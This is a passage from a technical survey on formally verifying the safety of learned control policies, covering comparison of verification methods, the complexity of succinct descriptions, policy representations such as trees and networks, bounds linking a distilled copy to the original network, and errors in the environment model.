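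These comparisons leave out probabilities because the method treats every possible outcome of an action alike. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, extended the method to compute upper and lower bounds on the probability that a neural policy becomes unsafe. Refinement is harder in this version because a counterexample may consist of many runs and can be a false alarm for several reasons. The extended method produced useful bounds on problems where translating the network into the input language of existing probabilistic model checkers was ineffective.

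## How structure, fidelity and the environment model set the cost

The methods discussed so far solve different tasks under different assumptions, so we cannot rank them by running time or success rate. It is fairer to compare what each proof covers and what the engineer has to supply.

| Form of the policy | Property and horizon | Guarantee | Knowledge of the environment | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
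| Small Markov chain, Pathak and colleagues | Collision probability, unlimited steps | Exact for the estimated chain | Simulator and hand-written motions | Errors in the estimates; repair may hurt the task |
| Grid of boxes, Jin and colleagues | "Always" and "eventually", mostly unlimited | Proof for every run, with false alarms | Equations of motion | Boxes multiply with each variable |
| Tree copied from a network, Bastani and colleagues | Never losing at toy Pong, unlimited; cart-pole, 10 steps | Proof for the tree; for cart-pole, on linearised motion | Equations of motion | Copying errors; large trees on hard tasks |
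| Tree trained directly, König and colleagues | Safety or reaching a goal, up to 200 steps | Proof for every run, with false alarms | Equations of motion | Memory |
| Tree within a stated loss, Kinská and colleagues | Reach-avoid, rewards and LTL, unlimited | Loss of at most ε from the initial state | The whole MDP | Solving the MDP first |
| Finite-state controller, Carr and colleagues | LTL and expected cost, unlimited | Exact for the controller | A POMDP with known probabilities | Lost performance; extra memory states |
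| Program with an invariant, Zhu and colleagues | Safety, unlimited | Proof for the network and its shield | Equations and limits on disturbances | Finding the invariant; checks at run time |
| Plan over learned skills, Delgrange and colleagues | Discounted reach-avoid, unlimited | Statistical bound, too loose at the measured losses | Simulator and map of rooms | Learning an accurate model of each room |
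| Unchanged network, Gross | PCTL, limited or unlimited | Exact for the network | An MDP with few enough reachable states | One query per reachable state |

Proofs that a property holds for unlimited time rely on either a finite model or an argument that the system keeps returning to a known set of states.

### Why a short description can be hard to check

Given a complete list of states and transitions, a model checker can check whether a collision is reachable by following each transition at most once, so the time grows in proportion to the length of the list. But engineers describe large systems by rules, and the list those rules generate can be exponentially longer than the rules.

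Suppose 50 bits describe a robot and its surroundings, and a circuit of a few hundred logic gates computes the next 50 bits, including the effect of the policy's action. The system can have up to $2^{50}$ states, or about $10^{15}$. A checker could run the circuit repeatedly and test each state for a collision, storing only the current state and a step counter. It could stop after $2^{50}$ steps, because by then the run must have repeated a state and would only revisit states already checked. But at a billion steps per second this could take 13 days, and with 60 bits it could take about 37 years.

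The class PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and no time limit. Reachability from a short description is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in the class, and UMass' *Lecture 14* lists it as a standard example. It is this hard because a computer with limited memory is itself a system with a short description. A small circuit computes its next memory contents, and whether its program ever prints "yes" is a reachability question. A fast method that worked for every short description would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly, which most computer scientists consider impossible.

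The study of such descriptions began with Galperin and Wigderson, who showed in *Succinct representations of graphs* (1983) that a large class of graph problems becomes NP-hard when the description is short, and found no nontrivial problem that stayed easy. In 1986, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis studied problems that are already hard when the graph is listed explicitly, such as finding a path that visits every node exactly once. According to *A Survey of the Complexity of Succinctly Encoded Problems* (2016), many of these become NEXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve them in polynomial time. *Complexity of problems on graphs represented as OBDDs* (1999) calls the general pattern an exponential blow-up.

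A simple policy isn't necessarily easy to check. A tree with one leaf always takes the same action, but if the environment's rules carry out a long computation, predicting whether the robot ever crashes can be just as hard as with a complex policy. Schilling and colleagues proved hardness for the reverse case, in which the environment is trivial and the tree carries out the computation.

The difficulty of checking a description depends on its form as well as its length. Reachability is easy to check when the description is a list of cases, each of which lets the system move from any state in one region to any state in another, because the checker can treat each case as a node and work out which cases can follow one another. Trainify's model of boxes works in much the same way. But some simple rules need a very long list. To say that 49 bits keep their values, the list needs a separate case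 for each of their $2^{49}$ combinations.

Experiments also suggest that a model's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. König and colleagues ran VESPA on pruned and unpruned trees. Pruning removes nodes without changing any actions, and it had no systematic effect. On mountain car, 26 of 30 runs ended with a complete proof in one group and 27 of 30 in the other. Kinská and colleagues found no clear correlation between a model's size and their tool's running time.

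### Parity, and the questions each form can answer

Some rules are short in one form and very long in another. Suppose a robot must press a button when an odd number of the $n$ switches are on, a rule known as parity. A decision tree has to test every switch on every path, because flipping an untested switch would change the right answer. It therefore needs $2^n$ leaves, or about a billion for 30 switches.

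A neural network needs only $n$ hidden units. It adds up the switches that are on to get a whole number $s$, then computes

$$\mathrm{relu}(s) - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(s-1) + 2\,\mathrm{relu}(s-2) - \dots \pm 2\,\mathrm{relu}(s-n+1),$$

which alternates between 0 and 1 as $s$ increases. With three switches on, for example, it gives 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. A finite-state controller that reads the switches one at a time needs just two memory states, "even so far" and "odd so far".

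Parity is an extreme case, but a milder version of the problem arises whenever an action depends on comparing two variables. If two cars' speeds can each take 100 values, a tree that tests one speed at a time needs at least 199 leaves to decide whether the first car is faster. A single test on the difference between the speeds is enough. dtControl 2+ε therefore allows tests on weighted sums of variables, and it takes more candidate tests from the conditions in the model's description. But with such tests the leaves are no longer boxes, and VESPA needs boxes to cut its reachable sets exactly.

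Darwiche and Marquis (2002), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, studied this trade-off for logical formulas. They call one form at least as succinct as another if it can express everything the other can with at most a polynomial increase in length. They also asked which of eight questions about a formula can be answered in polynomial time when it is written in each form. The table gives part of their succinctness ranking, from most to least succinct. Some of the ranking depends on standard unproved assumptions.

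| Form | Restriction | Questions that become easy |
|---|---|---|
| NNF | Any graph of "and" and "or", with "not" only on single variables | None |
| DNNF | The parts of an "and" share no variables | Can the formula be true? Does a given clause follow from it? In which cases is it true? |
| d-DNNF | The parts of an "or" also exclude one another | Is it always true? Does a given combination of values make it true? In how many cases is it true? |
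| OBDD | Tests one variable at a time, in a fixed order | Are two formulas equivalent? |
| OBDD with one order for all formulas | The same order everywhere | Does one formula imply another? |
| MODS | Lists every case in which the formula is true | No more |

The last row shows that a complete list can be far longer than an OBDD without making any more of the questions easy.

For a policy, the formula can be one that is true in the states where the robot drives forward. Whether the robot ever drives forward with an obstacle directly ahead is then one of the easy questions for every form except NNF. Darwiche and Marquis don't rank decision trees, but all eight questions are easy for a tree, because its leaves don't overlap and a checker can compare two trees leaf by leaf. However, a tree can be much longer, as the parity example shows. Neural networks belong with NNF, since they can reproduce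 any graph of "and" and "or".

The same contrast exists between finite-state controllers and recurrent networks. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes recurrent networks as hard to check in general. Carr and colleagues note that the solver-based methods for these networks scale exponentially with the number of variables and work only for networks with ReLU units.

The eight questions concern a single decision. To follow a set of states through one step, a checker must combine the set with the rule for that step, then remove the variables that describe the old state. An OBDD with one fixed order makes the first operation easy but not the second, and DNNF does the opposite. Of the forms in the paper that make any useful questions easy, only MODS and DNF make both operations easy. DNF is a plain list of alternative cases, and VESPA's collection of boxes resembles it. Even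 when both operations are easy, each step can multiply the number of cases, so a long run can exhaust the memory.

### What a proof about a copy shows about the original

Suppose an engineer proves that a tree $\hat\pi$ is safe but wants to keep using the network $\pi$ that it imitates. Let $F(\pi)$ and $F(\hat\pi)$ be the probabilities that the network and the tree, respectively, fail within $n$ steps. Suppose also that, at each step of the network's runs, the probability of being in a state where the tree would act differently is at most $\delta$.

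Imagine running both policies from the same start with the same luck, so that whenever they take the same action in the same state, they also reach the same next state. The two runs are then identical until the first disagreement. In a run without any disagreement, either both policies fail or neither does. The failure probabilities can therefore differ by no more than the probability of at least one disagreement, and that is at most the sum of the probabilities for the separate steps:

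$$|F(\pi)-F(\hat\pi)| \;\le\; \Pr(\text{at least one disagreement}) \;\le\; n\delta.$$

For policies that choose at random, $\delta$ is the average of half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities.

With $\delta = 0.001$ and $n = 200$, the bound is 0.2. A network could agree with a perfectly safe copy 99.9% of the time and still fail in a fifth of its runs. This would happen if an obstacle appeared in 20% of runs, once per run and equally often at each of the 200 steps, and the copy braked but the network didn't. At 99% agreement, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

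The bound treats every disagreement as a failure, although many cost little. The lemma behind VIPER's loss, which adds up the expected cost of each differing choice, gives a tighter bound. If the only reward is a penalty of 1 for failing, it becomes

$$F(\pi) \le F(\hat\pi) + n\delta u,$$

where $u$ is the most that one different action can add to the risk of failure if the copy makes every later choice. A model checker can compute $u$ because it depends only on the copy and the environment. For the slow policy in the corridor example, $u$ is 0.3, because backing off fast doubles the immediate collision risk from 0.3 to 0.6. The bound then falls from 0.2 to 0.06.

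The engineer still has to measure how often the policies disagree. If they never disagree in 3,000 independent runs of the network, then with 95% confidence they disagree in at most 0.1% of its runs. But if the network never fails in those 3,000 runs, the same bound applies to its failure rate, without using the copy. Unless $u$ is small, the proof about the copy adds nothing to ordinary testing of the network.

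Deploying the copy removes this gap, because the proof then covers the policy that acts. Hudák and colleagues, for example, extract a controller that matches the network's decisions on sampled runs as closely as possible, but they evaluate the controller itself, so a poor match may lower its performance without invalidating the result. The shield of Zhu and colleagues also avoids the gap, because their proof holds whatever action the network proposes. COOL-MC has no gap because it checks the original network.

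### How the environment model limits the proof

The environment usually accounts for most of the checker's work. If it has $|S|$ reachable states, the policy has $|N|$ memory states and the automaton for the property has $|Q|$ states, the combined system can have up to

$$|S| \cdot |N| \cdot |Q|$$

states. A drone model with 520,000 states, a controller with five memory nodes and an automaton with three states could give 7.8 million.

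Often not all pairs are reachable. For the corridor robot and the rule that it may be near the obstacle at most once, only 10 of the 12 pairs are reachable, or 7 if the checker stops as soon as the rule is broken.

The COOL-MC checks showed that this product does not include the number of nodes in a tree or units in a network. Halving the number of memory nodes halves the maximum, and removing an environment variable with ten values can divide it by ten.

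Tree size matters more when states are continuous, because VESPA may cut each box into as many pieces as there are leaves. A 39-node tree has 20 leaves, so ten steps could produce $20^{10}$ boxes, or about $10^{13}$, though in practice most of the pieces are empty.

A correct proof can also give a false result about the real robot if the model is wrong. In the corridor model, the robot drifts towards the obstacle with probability $p = 0.1$. For the slow policy and any value of $p$, the probability of eventually colliding is

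$$x_s = \frac{0.3\,p}{1-0.7\,p}.$$

If the real robot drifts one time in five, its risk is 7.0% instead of 3.2%, and it breaks the 5% limit. By the same formula, the policy meets the limit as long as $p$ is at most 14.9%, which an engineer can test on the real robot. If the robot drifted on 20 of 200 departures from the start, the engineer could be 95% confident that the condition holds.

The argument about copies also bounds the effect of errors in the environment model. If the model's next-state probabilities differ from the real ones by at most $\eta$ at every step, in the same measure as for random policies, the failure probabilities over $n$ steps differ by at most $n\eta$. Delgrange and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for latent models, with the average transition loss in place of $\eta$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$ in place of $n$.

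A missing transition is more serious when the property requires that something never happen, because the proof may hold only because that transition is missing. 10,000 trials without a collision do not rule out a collision probability of about 0.03% per step, or about 6% over 200 steps.

The model may also leave out something that affects what happens next, as the leaves of a U-tree can. Gross and Spieker explicitly assume that this does not happen. Suppose the corridor floor is dry on half of all days and wet on the other half, and the robot never drifts on a dry floor but drifts 20% of the time on a wet one. A model that omits the weather uses the average drift rate of 10%, which looks correct. For 20 trips in one day, it predicts a 48% chance of at least one collision, but the true chance is zero on a dry day and 76% on a wet one. Adding the weather to the state corrects the model but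 can double the number of states to check.
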